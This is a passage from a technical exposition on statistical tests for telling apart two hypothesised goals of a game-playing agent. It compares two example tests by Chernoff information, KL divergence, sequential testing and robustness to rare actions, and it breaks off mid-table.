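*Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) gives the minimum Chernoff information for a given total variation. For FORK, whose total variation is 0.4, the minimum is 0.087. This is exactly FORK's score, so no test with the same total variation has a lower long-run rate. For TURN-BACK the minimum is 0.020, about an eighth of the actual value.

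### Repeating the best test

*Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) proves that, with two hypotheses and a fixed budget of n trials, repeating the candidate test with the greatest Chernoff information makes errors shrink at the fastest possible rate. Mixing tests in a planned order, at random or in response to earlier actions can't improve that rate. The theorem assumes that in each test every action possible under one goal is also possible under the other, which is true of both invented tests.

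The argument with the third agent shows why adapting doesn't help. If the third agent follows the intermediate distribution for each test it is given, each trial moves its record away from either goal's typical records by that test's C on average, which is at most the highest C available. So however the tester chooses the tests, one of the two real agents will produce a record like the third agent's with a probability of about exp(−n × the highest C) or more.

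Mixing two tests can lower the rate below the average of their Chernoff informations. If the tester alternates FORK and TURN-BACK, the same value of s must be used for both. The best s is 0.5 for FORK alone and 0.79 for TURN-BACK alone. For the mix, the best s is about 0.7, which gives a rate of 0.112 per trial, while the average of the two Chernoff informations is 0.123.

The theorem is about the rate at which errors shrink, so it doesn't settle which tests to run when there are only a few trials. With two trials, running FORK twice gives an error of 0.30 and running TURN-BACK twice gives 0.32, but running each once gives 0.27. The FORK trial helps whenever the agent stays in TURN-BACK, as it usually does.

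With three goal hypotheses, errors on a repeated test shrink at a rate equal to the smallest Chernoff information among the three pairs, a result Park and Lee (2026) recall in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*. A tester may therefore have to divide the trials among tests that separate different pairs. Choosing each test based on earlier results can then help. In an example from Nitinawarat and colleagues, a tester looks for an event at one of three places with sensors that are wrong 10% of the time. Always checking the most likely place gives a rate of at least 0.45, compared with 0.34 for the best plan fixed in advance.

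### Trading one mistake against the other

Chernoff information treats the two mistakes alike, while each KL divergence gives the best rate for one mistake when the tester only caps the probability of the other. Many testers want something in between, such as a modest rate for misses and a much faster one for false accusations. Blahut describes all achievable pairs of rates with a single curve.

If misses must shrink as exp(−nx), the best rate for wrong announcements of the coin goal is the smallest KL(d‖q) among all distributions d with KL(d‖p) of at most x. The best d always has the form p^s q^(1−s), rescaled to add up to 1. As s goes from 0 to 1, d moves from q to p, and the pair of rates moves along the curve. At s = 0, misses shrink at rate KL(q‖p) and wrong announcements don't shrink exponentially. At s = 1, wrong announcements shrink at rate KL(p‖q) and misses only stay below a fixed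 limit, as in the Chernoff–Stein lemma. Where the two rates are equal, both are the Chernoff information C.

| Required rate for misses | Best rate for wrong announcements, FORK | Best rate for wrong announcements, TURN-BACK |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.339 | 2.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.134 | 0.885 |
| 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.54 |
| 0.158 | 0.037 | 0.158 |
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | none |

TURN-BACK is better over most of the range, and FORK is better only when the tester wants misses to shrink at a rate above about 0.21. The conflict between the two KL rankings therefore looks smaller, because FORK's advantage in KL(q‖p) matters only to a tester who accepts that wrong announcements will hardly shrink.

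The slope of the curve is the amount by which one error's decay rate rises for each unit the other's falls. At the point where the two rates are equal, it is s/(1 − s). In FORK, lowering the decay rate of misses by 0.01 raises the decay rate of the other error by 0.01. In TURN-BACK, the same change raises it by nearly 0.04.

To move along the curve, the tester changes the total log-likelihood ratio required to announce the coin goal. Blahut proves that every point on the curve has a threshold that keeps the probability of each mistake below exp(−n × its rate) for any number of trials n. Suppose the tester wants a miss probability of at most 1% and a wrong-announcement probability of at most one in a million. The curve guarantees this with 40 trials of TURN-BACK or 99 of FORK. An exact count shows that 31 trials of TURN-BACK are enough if the tester announces the coin goal after two turns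 back. Announcing it after one would break the one-in-a-million limit, since a right-end agent has about a 31-in-a-million chance of turning back in 31 trials.

The curve applies to testers who must always name a goal. *Beyond Hoeffding and Chernoff* (2025), on tests that tell quantum states apart, shows that if the tester may also call a result inconclusive, both mistakes can shrink at their full KL rates while the chance of an inconclusive result shrinks to zero. This also holds for ordinary tests. In the earlier example with 100 trials of FORK, the tester could name the right-end goal only after at most 38 upper paths and call any result from 39 to 61 inconclusive. Almost all the misses, 3.4% of coin-seekers, would then become inconclusive results, and only about 4 verdicts in 100 billion would be wrong, compared with about 1.6 in 100,000 for a tester who must always name a goal.

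### What the exponent leaves out

*A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) gives a more precise formula, which it credits to Efron and Truax in 1968:

Bayes error ≈ (K/√n) exp(−nC)

The constant K depends on the prior and on how the evidence varies near the intermediate distribution. For FORK with equal priors and an even number of trials, K is just under 1. After 100 trials the formula gives an error probability of 1.63 × 10⁻⁵, within 5% of the exact value, while ½ exp(−nC) is about five times too high.

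The prior affects only K. If the coin goal has a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.5, FORK's error after 50 trials is 0.0006 instead of 0.0017, but further trials reduce it at nearly the same rate. In TURN-BACK it also matters which goal is less likely. The factor in front of the upper limit is 0.09 when the coin goal has the 0.05 prior and 0.51 when the right-end goal does. Closing that gap takes about 11 more trials, and C is the same either way.

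The rate also does not depend on how heavily each mistake is penalized. Park and Lee prove that it depends only on which verdicts are wrong under which hypothesis. A heavier penalty still means more trials. Penalizing misses 100 times more heavily adds about 26 trials in FORK and 23 in TURN-BACK. Applying the same increase to wrong announcements instead adds about 26 trials in FORK but only about 6 in TURN-BACK. These additions are the same whether the target error is one in a thousand or one in a billion, so they matter a great deal in a short test and little in a long one.

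### Costs that depend on what the agent did

Kelbert and Kalimulina study a kind of cost that does change the rate. In their setup, the cost of a wrong verdict depends on the observations themselves. Each action a has a weight φ(a), and the cost of a wrong verdict is the product of the weights of all the actions in the record. The loss then shrinks at a rate they call the weighted Chernoff information:

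max over s of −ln Σ φ(a) p(a)^s q(a)^(1−s)

With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary C.

Because the weights multiply, small differences have large effects. If each lower path in FORK raises the loss from a wrong verdict by 10%, the rate falls from 0.087 to 0.040. If each raises it by 20%, the rate is −0.004, so the expected loss grows slowly with more trials even though the tester is wrong less often.

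Few testers of goals will have costs like these. If a tester considers misses worse than false accusations, the cost depends on the verdict and not on the agent's actions. If a tester considers a wrong verdict ten times worse when the agent has ever turned back, the cost does depend on the actions, but a weight that never exceeds ten changes only the constant, not the rate.

The weighted score is also harder to interpret as a measure of how well a test separates two goals. Kelbert and Kalimulina compare two bell curves, one with mean 0 and variance 1, the other with mean 3 and variance 2. Their weight is 1 at zero and falls off on either side. As they make it fall off faster, the rate rises from 0.80 to 0.98 and then to 1.49. They attribute the rise to better discrimination, since the weight favors observations typical of the first hypothesis. But a weight below 1 reduces the loss by itself.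 Giving every action in FORK a weight of ½ would raise its rate from 0.087 to 0.780 without making any verdict more accurate.

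## Testing that stops when the evidence suffices

A tester who checks the evidence after every trial doesn't have to fix the number of trials in advance. If the agent turns back in the first trial of an 18-trial run of TURN-BACK, the other 17 can't change the verdict, so the tester can stop. Tests can then be compared by their average number of trials, which depends on the agent's actual goal. At the limits used below, FORK takes about 15 trials under either goal. TURN-BACK takes about 5 if the agent wants the coin and 21 if it wants the right-hand end.

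### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The standard method comes from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Before testing, the tester sets an upper and a lower limit for the total log-likelihood ratio, which starts at zero. After each trial the tester

1. names the coin goal if the total has reached the upper limit;
2. names the right-end goal if it has reached the lower limit;
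3. otherwise runs another trial.

Limits of 99 to 1 in either direction keep the probability of each mistake to about 1%. Their natural logarithms are 4.60 and −4.60. With equal priors, the tester stops as soon as one goal's probability reaches 0.99.

The upper limit keeps the probability of a wrong announcement at or below 1/99, by the second step of the proof of the Chernoff–Stein lemma. That argument also works for records of different lengths, so checking after each trial doesn't raise this bound. The same argument with the goals swapped gives the same bound on the probability of a miss.

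To cap the probability of wrongly announcing the coin goal at α and the probability of missing it at β, Wald suggested stopping when the likelihood ratio reaches (1 − β)/α or β/(1 − α). Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that these limits guarantee only that the two error probabilities add up to at most α + β. The limits 1/α and β guarantee each cap separately. With caps of 1%, this raises the threshold from 99 to 1 to 100 to 1, which changes nothing for FORK or TURN-BACK because no running total lands between those values.

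Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other stopping rule with error probabilities at least as low takes fewer trials on average under either goal. Their theorem is about repeating one test, so it doesn't help a tester decide which test to repeat.

### FORK and TURN-BACK at limits of 99 to 1

Each trial of FORK moves the total by 0.85, so the tester stops when one path is six trials ahead of the other. Stopping at a lead of five would give an error rate of 1.4%, compared with 0.6% at six. The true goal's path gains an average lead of 0.4 per trial. When testing stops, its lead is six 99.4% of the time and minus six 0.6% of the time, for an average of 5.93. The test therefore takes an average of 5.93 / 0.4 = 14.8 trials.

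In TURN-BACK, the test ends at the first turn back or after 21 stays in a row, which reach the lower limit. An agent that wants the right-hand end therefore takes 21 trials almost every time. A coin-seeker takes (1 − 0.8²¹)/0.2 = 4.95 trials on average.

| Test | Average trials, coin goal true | Average trials, right-end goal true | Misses | Wrong announcements | Fixed number of trials for a 1% error |
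|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORK | 14.8 | 14.8 | 0.62% | 0.62% | 31 |
| TURN-BACK | 5.0 | 21.0 | 0.92% | 0.002% | 18 |

Stopping early halves the number of trials needed in FORK. In TURN-BACK, it saves trials only on coin-seekers. Right-end agents take 21 trials instead of the fixed plan's 18, because the fixed plan's 1% error rate is an average over the two goals, which lets the tester miss 1.8% of coin-seekers.

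With these limits, TURN-BACK takes fewer trials than FORK on average if the prior of the coin goal is above about 0.39. A tester with a low prior may prefer to stop when either goal reaches a probability of 0.99, which moves both limits. At a prior of 0.05, the tester can clear an agent in FORK once it has taken the lower path two more times than the upper path, or in TURN-BACK after eight stays. FORK then takes 5.6 trials on average and TURN-BACK 7.8, because most of the agents want the right-hand end and FORK clears them faster. With such loose limits for clearing an agent, either test misses about one coin-seeker in six.

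### The limit divided by the KL divergence

If the agent wants the coin, each trial adds KL(p‖q) to the total on average. The tester decides whether to run a trial from earlier results alone and so can't pick out the trials that will go well. It follows that

average total at stopping = average number of trials × KL(true goal‖false goal)

*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) proves this identity for any stopping rule with a finite average length. The proof also covers testers who mix several tests, where each test contributes its average number of runs times its own KL divergence.

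If the total always stopped exactly at the correct limit, its average would equal the limit, which gives

average number of trials ≈ limit / KL(true goal‖false goal)

For FORK this is 4.60/0.339 = 13.6 trials, compared with the exact 14.8. For TURN-BACK with a right-end agent it is 4.60/0.223 = 20.6, compared with 21.

A slightly smaller figure is a strict minimum. Deshmukh, Bhashyam and Veeravalli (2019), in *Sequential Controlled Sensing for Composite Multihypothesis Testing*, give a lower bound that holds for every rule whose error probability is at most α under each hypothesis. With two goals and one test, the average number of trials is at least

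(1 − 2α) ln((1 − α)/α) / KL(true goal‖false goal)

The numerator is 4.50 for an α of 1%, so FORK needs at least 13.3 trials. The bound holds at any α, unlike the error exponents for a fixed number of trials, which describe only long tests.

Early stopping also lets the tester achieve both KL rates at once. With a fixed number of trials, FORK's Bayes error shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.087 per trial, the Chernoff information. With early stopping, both errors shrink at a rate of 0.339 per trial, measured against the average number of trials. The saving grows as the tester requires a lower error. Reaching an error of one in a million takes about 130 trials of FORK with a fixed number and an average of 42.5 with Wald's method.

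### When one action carries too much evidence

For TURN-BACK with a coin-seeker, the formula gives 4.60/2.26 = 2.0 trials, but the true average is 5.0 because the agent turns back in only one trial in five. A single turn back provides 12.2 nats when 4.6 would be enough, and the surplus raises the KL divergence without making the agent turn back sooner. With limits of 9 to 1, the formula gives less than one trial.

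The overshoot is the amount by which the total passes the limit. *Wald-Kernel* (2015), a paper on sequential detection, states that the formula assumes the evidence from any single trial is much smaller than either limit. The evidence from one FORK trial is 0.85 and the limit is 4.60, so the assumption is tolerable there, but it fails badly in TURN-BACK.

The formula can even rank tests wrongly. Suppose a coin-seeker takes some action in 5% of trials and a right-end agent takes it once in a billion. The action gives 17.7 nats of evidence, and KL(p‖q) is 0.84. For a coin-seeker, the formula predicts an average of 5.5 trials, compared with 13.6 for FORK. The true average is 19.8, so FORK is faster.

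The surplus does lower TURN-BACK's rate of wrong announcements, to about 2 in 100,000 instead of the 1 in 100 the tester asked for. Using the actual rates of the two errors raises the lower bound from 2.0 trials to 4.7. Hardly any test with the same two predictions could be faster at those error rates, but the rates are stricter than the tester needs.

Balsubramani finds the same pattern, on a much smaller scale, in data from an e-mail marketing experiment. Of the customers who received an e-mail, 1.25% bought something, compared with 0.57% of the control group. Wald's method, applied separately to purchases and to website visits, took 2% to 14% more observations than the lower bound for the requested error rates. The excess was only 0.1% to 0.8% over the bound for the error rates the method actually achieved. A rare action causes a large overshoot only if a single occurrence is nearly conclusive.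 Purchases are rare, but each one adds only 0.79 nats, so several have to accumulate before the total reaches a limit.

Fischer and Ramdas reduce the waste by raising the running likelihood ratio slightly along the way and cutting it off at the limit, in a way that preserves the error guarantee. In simulations with normally distributed data and only an upper limit, this saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations, with the largest savings where single observations carried the most evidence. It wouldn't help with TURN-BACK, because the tester has to wait for the agent to turn back anyway, and stopping after 20 stays instead of 21 would miss 1.2% of coin-seekers.

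### How strict the limits must be

When the limits are far apart, the evidence from TURN-BACK passes the upper limit by about 5.7 nats on average, about half the net evidence a coin-seeker gains from one turn back to the next. The formula leaves out this surplus, so its relative error is roughly 5.7 divided by the upper limit.

| Limits | Formula, TURN-BACK with a coin-seeker | True average |
|---|---|---|
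| 99 to 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 10⁴ to 1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 10⁶ to 1 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 10¹² to 1 | 12.2 | 15.0 |
| 10²⁵ to 1 | 25.4 | 28.2 |

As the limit gets stricter, the formula's estimate grows steadily, but the true average rises in steps of about five trials, one step for each additional turn back the tester requires. At 10⁴ to 1 one turn back is still usually enough, so the formula is more accurate there than at a million to 1, where the tester always needs two. The steps also make the formula's error rise and fall, from about 10% at 10¹⁴ to 1 back up to nearly 20% at 10¹⁶ to 1. Averaged over these swings, the error falls to 10% only at about 10²⁵ to 1, far stricter than any test would need.

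In FORK the total can pass the limit by at most 0.85, so the formula is accurate to within 10% for any limits stricter than about 5,000 to 1, and it also happens to be at 99 to 1. Wald's method has corrections for overshoot, mostly by David Siegmund, but they become exact only as the error probabilities go to zero. For two tests this simple, a direct calculation is easier. When one action is enough to decide between the hypotheses, the average wait for a coin-seeker is close to 1 divided by the action's probability.

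### Chernoff's rule for choosing the next test

Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted 1992) opens with a scientist whose first experiments are tentative and who becomes more definite as data come in. His 1973 review, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, treats Wald's problem as a special and "slightly degenerate" case because the experimenter only decides whether to repeat the same experiment. In the general problem, the experimenter also chooses which experiment to run next.

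The 1959 rule applies the formula to whichever goal currently looks true. For two goals it works as follows.

1. Add up the evidence so far and note which goal is ahead.
2. Run the test with the largest KL divergence from the leading goal's prediction to its rival's.
3. Stop when the lead reaches the limit, and name the leading goal.

With three or more goals, the tester chooses a random mixture of tests that maximizes the leading goal's smallest divergence from any rival.

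When the coin goal is ahead, the rule compares KL(p‖q), which is 2.26 for TURN-BACK and 0.339 for FORK, and runs TURN-BACK. When the right-end goal is ahead, it compares KL(q‖p), which is 0.223 for TURN-BACK and 0.339 for FORK, and runs FORK. The best test therefore depends on which goal is ahead, even with only two goals.

With a fixed number of trials, the tester can do no better in the long run than to repeat the test with the largest Chernoff information. A fixed plan has to make both mistakes unlikely by the same deadline, whatever the agent's goal. With early stopping, the limits keep both mistakes unlikely, and the choice of test affects only how soon the total reaches the correct limit. That limit is the upper one for a coin-seeker and the lower one for a right-end agent. The best test may differ between the two, and the tester has only the results so far to guess which limit is correct.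 Nitinawarat and colleagues likewise note that past observations seem crucial when the tester can stop early.

They also prove that the rule is optimal in the long run. As the error probabilities go to zero, the average number of trials under each goal is no more than

ln(1/error) / (largest KL divergence from that goal to its rival)

apart from a factor that tends to 1, and no other method does better under either goal. Chernoff's proof assumed that every available test separates every pair of hypotheses. Adding the level with two identical doors to the list of tests would break that assumption. Nitinawarat and colleagues removed it by having the tester occasionally pick a test at random. They also gave a version with a separate limit for each verdict, based on the priors, that keeps the probability of each wrong verdict below a chosen cap. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments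 for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, had already extended Chernoff's result from a finite list of possibilities to infinitely many, which a tester needs if a goal hypothesis allows a range of probabilities for noticing the coin.

### What the rule gains on the two tests

The theorem describes very strict limits, so we also need to calculate what the rule achieves at ordinary ones. Suppose the tester starts with FORK because neither goal is ahead. If the agent takes the upper path once, the coin goal leads by 0.85 and the tester switches to TURN-BACK. If the agent then stays four times in a row, the lead disappears and the tester returns to FORK.

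| Limits | Method | Average trials, coin goal true | Average trials, right-end goal true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | FORK only | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 99 to 1 | TURN-BACK only | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| 99 to 1 | Chernoff's rule | 9.1 | 16.1 |
| 10⁶ to 1 | FORK only | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 10⁶ to 1 | TURN-BACK only | 10.0 | 62.0 |
| 10⁶ to 1 | Chernoff's rule | 14.2 | 43.6 |

When testing stops at odds of a million to 1, the rule is within about four trials of the better test under either goal, even though the tester doesn't know the goal in advance. At 99 to 1 it gains little, averaging 12.6 trials with equal priors against 13.0 for TURN-BACK alone. It is slower with coin-seekers because a few early results favoring the right-end goal move the tester to FORK, where evidence for the coin goal builds slowly.

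A tester can reduce this loss by waiting to switch from TURN-BACK to FORK until the right-end goal is ahead by more than 2 to 1. Reaching 99 to 1 then takes an average of about 7 trials for a coin-seeker and 17 for a right-end agent, or 12.0 overall with equal priors. Meeter, Pirie and Blot's *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* also found, in its own examples, that minor changes to Chernoff's procedures improved the results. It notes that Chernoff's theory lets the cost of sampling approach zero, which in effect allows large samples.

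Balsubramani tried the rule on a more realistic problem, simulating an adaptive exam that places grade-8 students in achievement levels using 268 items from a US national science assessment. For students close to a boundary between levels, the rule needed 1.29 to 1.68 times the theoretical minimum number of items when the allowed error was 1 in 10,000, and 2.59 to 3.98 times the minimum when it was 1 in 10. Most of the excess came from a stopping limit that was stricter than necessary, and some from early wrong guesses about the student's level.

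With only two levels, always choosing the item most informative at the boundary came closer to the minimum number of items than Chernoff's rule did, because the same item was best on both sides. With three levels, the best plan for one group of students in the middle level mixed two items, and for that group Chernoff's rule needed 5.6 to 25.7 fewer items than the simpler method.

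## Rare actions and errors in the predicted probabilities

Nobody has counted how often a right-end agent turns back in TURN-BACK. The predicted probability of 0.000001 comes from a choice model, and the true probability could be 0.001 or exactly 0. As it falls from 0.001 to 0, KL(p‖q) rises from 0.88 to infinity and Chernoff information doubles, while the other scores change by 15% or less. TURN-BACK's long-run lead over FORK also depends on the agent almost never acting at random. A slip rate of 1% removes nearly all of that lead, and allowing for the worst possible 1% error in the predictions puts FORK ahead.

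### How each score responds

The table varies the right-end agent's probability of turning back and keeps the coin-seeker's at 0.2.

| Score | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.88 | 2.26 | ∞ | 0.339 |
| Chernoff information | 0.110 | 0.158 | 0.223 | 0.087 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.084 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.082 |
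| Total variation | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.217 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.339 |
| Trials for a 1% error, equal priors | 27 | 18 | 18 | 31 |

KL(p‖q) contains the term 0.2 ln(0.2/q), where 0.2 and q are an action's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Each tenfold cut in q adds 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46 to this term, so the score grows without limit as q approaches zero. The matching term in KL(q‖p) is q ln(q/0.2), which vanishes as q shrinks, leaving only the evidence from staying.

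Total variation changes by exactly as much as q does, which is at most 0.001 here. In the Hellinger distance, q appears only in √(0.2q), which is 0.014 when q is 0.001 and 0.0004 when q is one in a million. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each prediction with the mixture of the two. The mixture's probability of turning back is at least half the coin-seeker's, so the ratio inside the logarithm can't exceed 2, however small q is.

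Chernoff information also has a ceiling, 0.223, but approaches it very slowly because it raises q to the power 1 − s. The best s for TURN-BACK is 0.79, and one in a million to the power 0.21 is still 0.055. The score is 0.186 when q is one in a trillion, and comes within 10% of the ceiling only when q falls to about 3 × 10⁻²³.

The last row shows that, for a tester who wants an error of 1%, cutting q from 0.001 to 0.000001 saves nine trials. Cutting it further, to zero, saves no more, although KL(p‖q) becomes infinite and Chernoff information rises by 41%. The extra Chernoff information reduces the number of trials only at much stricter error targets. For an error of one in a million, the tester needs 73 trials if q is 0.000001 and 59 if it is zero.

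### Decisive actions and guesses

A large change in KL(p‖q) can reflect a real difference between tests. Suppose a tester runs 18 trials and concludes that an agent has the coin goal if it turns back even once. The tester will misidentify 1.8% of right-end agents if q is 0.001, and about 0.002% if q is 0.000001. A tester who mainly wants to avoid this error has good reason to prefer the test with the smaller q, provided that q really is that small.

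A predicted probability of exactly zero is justified when the tester can run the agent's program and the program always picks its highest-valued action. In a fixed level, one run then shows what a right-end agent does every time. If the agent chooses with some randomness, a goal hypothesis alone rarely justifies a zero, because the agent can always move by mistake.

The exponential choice model described earlier gives turning back a probability of one in a million only if staying is worth 13.8 units more than turning back. If the true scale of the values is half the tester's estimate, the gap is 6.9 and the probability is 0.001. A factor-of-two error in the estimated scale therefore accounts for the whole difference between the first two columns of the table.

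The same mistake would hurt FORK's scores at least as much. Halving the scale moves FORK's probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers KL(p‖q) from 0.339 to 0.088. But a few hundred simulated runs would reveal the mistake in FORK, while in TURN-BACK they would show no turns back at either scale, or perhaps one, which is too few to reveal it.

### Estimating q from simulated runs

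Suppose the tester trains agents to want the right end and runs them 100 times in TURN-BACK. If q is one in a million, the chance of seeing even one turn back is about 1 in 10,000. The raw estimate of q will therefore almost certainly be 0, which makes the estimate of KL(p‖q) infinite.

The usual fix is add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary run for each possible action. With no turns back in 100 runs, the estimate becomes 1 in 102, or 0.0098. The table assumes that the tester knows the coin-seeker's probability of 0.2, which is much easier to estimate.

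| Score for TURN-BACK | 100 runs, smoothed | 10,000 runs, smoothed | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.43 | 1.34 | 2.26 |
| Chernoff information | 0.071 | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.066 | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.058 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| Total variation | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.223 |

After 100 runs, Chernoff information and Hellinger distance both rank FORK above TURN-BACK, but after 10,000 runs they rank TURN-BACK first. Smoothing lowers every score, but KL(p‖q) takes the most runs to recover.

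As long as no simulated agent turns back, the smoothed KL(p‖q) depends only on the number of runs and the imaginary count added to each action. With an imaginary count of one, it grows by about 0.46 with every tenfold increase in runs and would reach the true value after roughly a million. The score is just below FORK's 0.339 with 60 runs and just above it with 61. Adding half a run per action instead of a whole one raises the estimate after 100 runs from 0.43 to 0.57.

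Zero turns back in N runs is better reported as an upper limit on q, which is about 3/N at 95% confidence. For 100 runs the limit is 0.03 and KL(p‖q) is at least 0.23, so the tester can't say that TURN-BACK beats FORK on this score. For 10,000 runs the limit is 0.0003 and KL(p‖q) is at least 1.12, so the ranking is safe from sampling error. The same rule applies to real results, such as those of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent ran through the passable end wall in all 114 cases. That rules out a stopping rate above about 2.6% but not a rate of 1%.

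Instead of counting actions, a tester can train a second network to predict their probabilities. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for human behavior in *Mini-Psych-Agent*. They trained one network per task on human play in 25 psychological tasks, then used KL divergence to measure how far the action probabilities of language-model agents were from the network's. On average, the networks predicted the choices of people they had not seen before 37.6 percentage points better than chance. But an agent's own choices can take it into situations that people rarely reach, where Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the network's probabilities are extrapolations. They put the agent's distribution first in the divergence, so an action to which the network wrongly assigns almost no probability can dominate the score. TURN-BACK has the same weakness, because an agent trained with the coin at the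 end of the level has never stood beyond the coin, and any model fitted to its training behavior would have to extrapolate there.

Some scores don't require an estimate of each probability. Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, use one that equals ½ Σ (p − q)²/(p + q) when the priors are equal. To estimate it, they pool the samples from both hypotheses, join all the points into the tree with the shortest total length, and count the links between points from different hypotheses. Few links mean the hypotheses are easy to tell apart. The score never exceeds 1. It puts FORK's one-trial error between 0.30 and 0.42 and TURN-BACK's between 0.33 and 0.44, which are narrower ranges than the Bhattacharyya coefficient gives. This way of estimating it needs distances between measurements, so it would suit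 a test that records the agent's whole path better than one that records a choice between two actions.

### Trial counts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence

A tester who distrusts q could rank tests by a score that hardly depends on it. In July 2026, Richter and colleagues gave explicit constants for the 1/JS and 1/JS² rules described earlier. With equal priors, a target error e and the Jensen–Shannon divergence d in bits, the numbers of trials that are enough are

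- ln(1/e) / (d ln 2) if the tester adds up log-likelihood ratios;
- 2 ln(1/e) / d² if the tester takes a majority vote of single-trial verdicts.

For an error of 1%, the formula for adding up log-likelihood ratios gives 56 trials for FORK. For TURN-BACK it gives 64 if q is 0.001 and 62 if q is 0.000001 or zero, so mistakes about q barely affect the guarantee. But the guarantee is loose, since the true numbers are 31 for FORK and 18 to 27 for TURN-BACK. It also wrongly ranks FORK as the test that needs fewer trials.

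The proof explains why. Richter and colleagues start from the Chernoff limit on the error and replace C with smaller and smaller scores:

C ≥ −ln BC ≥ H² ≥ JS (in nats)

In FORK the four numbers are 0.087, 0.087, 0.084 and 0.082, so the loss is small. In TURN-BACK they are 0.158, 0.111, 0.105 and 0.075. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is insensitive to q because it caps the evidence from a turn back, but the cap also discards most of the evidence that makes TURN-BACK fast.

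For FORK, the majority-vote formula gives a guarantee of 654 trials, but 31 are enough because majority voting and adding up log-likelihood ratios are the same rule there. The formula doesn't cover TURN-BACK.

### Random slips

Under the choice model, a right-end agent turns back only if it wants to. If instead an agent with either goal acts at random in 1% of trials, choosing each action half the time, every probability becomes 0.99 times its old value plus 0.005. A coin-seeker then turns back with probability 0.203 and a right-end agent with probability 0.005, so the likelihood ratio of a turn back falls from 200,000 to about 41.

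| Score | TURN-BACK, no slips | TURN-BACK, 1% slips | FORK, 1% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 2.26 | 0.575 | 0.332 |
| Chernoff information | 0.158 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.081 |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.396 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.223 | 0.202 | 0.332 |

Slips reduce Chernoff information by about 2% in FORK and 45% in TURN-BACK. With slips included, FORK ranks first by Hellinger distance. The number of trials needed for a 1% error rises from 31 to 33 in FORK and from 18 to 30 in TURN-BACK.

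The slip rate sets a minimum for every probability, so no score can be infinite, and q hardly affects the scores, which depend on the slip rate instead. At a slip rate of 0.1%, KL(p‖q) for TURN-BACK is 1.02. The slip rate is much easier to measure than a probability of one in a million, because the tester can run the agent in a level where both goals call for the same action and count the exceptions. At a slip rate of 1%, 10,000 runs would show about 50 exceptions, since half the slips choose the sensible action by chance.

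The right allowance for slips also depends on what counts as an action. In a game, the agent chooses again at every step, and returning to the coin takes many steps to the left. If each slip lasts one step, slips will almost never produce a full return. A 1% slip rate is then reasonable if the test records any step to the left, but far too high if it records whether the agent reaches the coin.

### Huber's least favorable pair

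The predictions can be wrong in ways other than random slips. In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber studied how to test two hypotheses when each prediction is right only most of the time. In his model, an agent with the coin goal follows p with probability 1 − η and any other distribution with probability η, and an agent with the right-end goal does the same with q. The contamination rate η is how much error the tester allows for.

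Huber's solution is a pair of distributions, one allowed under each goal, that are the hardest to tell apart. They are called least favorable. For a test with two actions they are easy to find, because the worst contamination makes each kind of agent behave as much like the other as it can. With η = 1%, the coin-seeker's extra 1% all goes to staying and the right-end agent's all goes to turning back:

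| Action | p* (coin goal) | q* (right-end goal) | p*/q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| turns back | 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 | 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010 | 19.8 |
| stays | 0.802 | 0.990 | 0.81 |

For tests with more actions, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* restates Huber's general method. The tester sets a floor below 1 and a ceiling above 1 for the likelihood ratio p/q, chosen so that each goal's adjusted probabilities add up to 1. Where the ratio is above the ceiling, the tester raises the right-end goal's probability until the ratio equals the ceiling. Where the ratio is below the floor, the tester raises the coin goal's probability until the ratio equals the floor.

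To score a test robustly, the tester computes the least favorable pair, p* and q*, and applies a divergence to them instead of p and q. The same pair works for nearly every score. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) cites a theorem by Huber and Strassen that this pair minimizes all f-divergences at once, including total variation, Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and both directions of KL. Each of these scores, computed from the pair, is therefore the lowest it could be within the allowance. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows the same for every exponent in the Chernoff sum when the tester allows each prediction to be off by up to a fixed total variation.

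With η = 1%, KL(p*‖q*) for TURN-BACK is 0.40 if q is 0.001 and 0.42 if q is 0.000001 or 0. The original scores for these three values of q were 0.88, 2.26 and infinity. The robust score barely depends on q because q* is about 0.01 in every case.

| Allowance | Trials for a 1% error, FORK | Trials, TURN-BACK | Chernoff, FORK | Chernoff, TURN-BACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31 | 18 | 0.087 | 0.158 |
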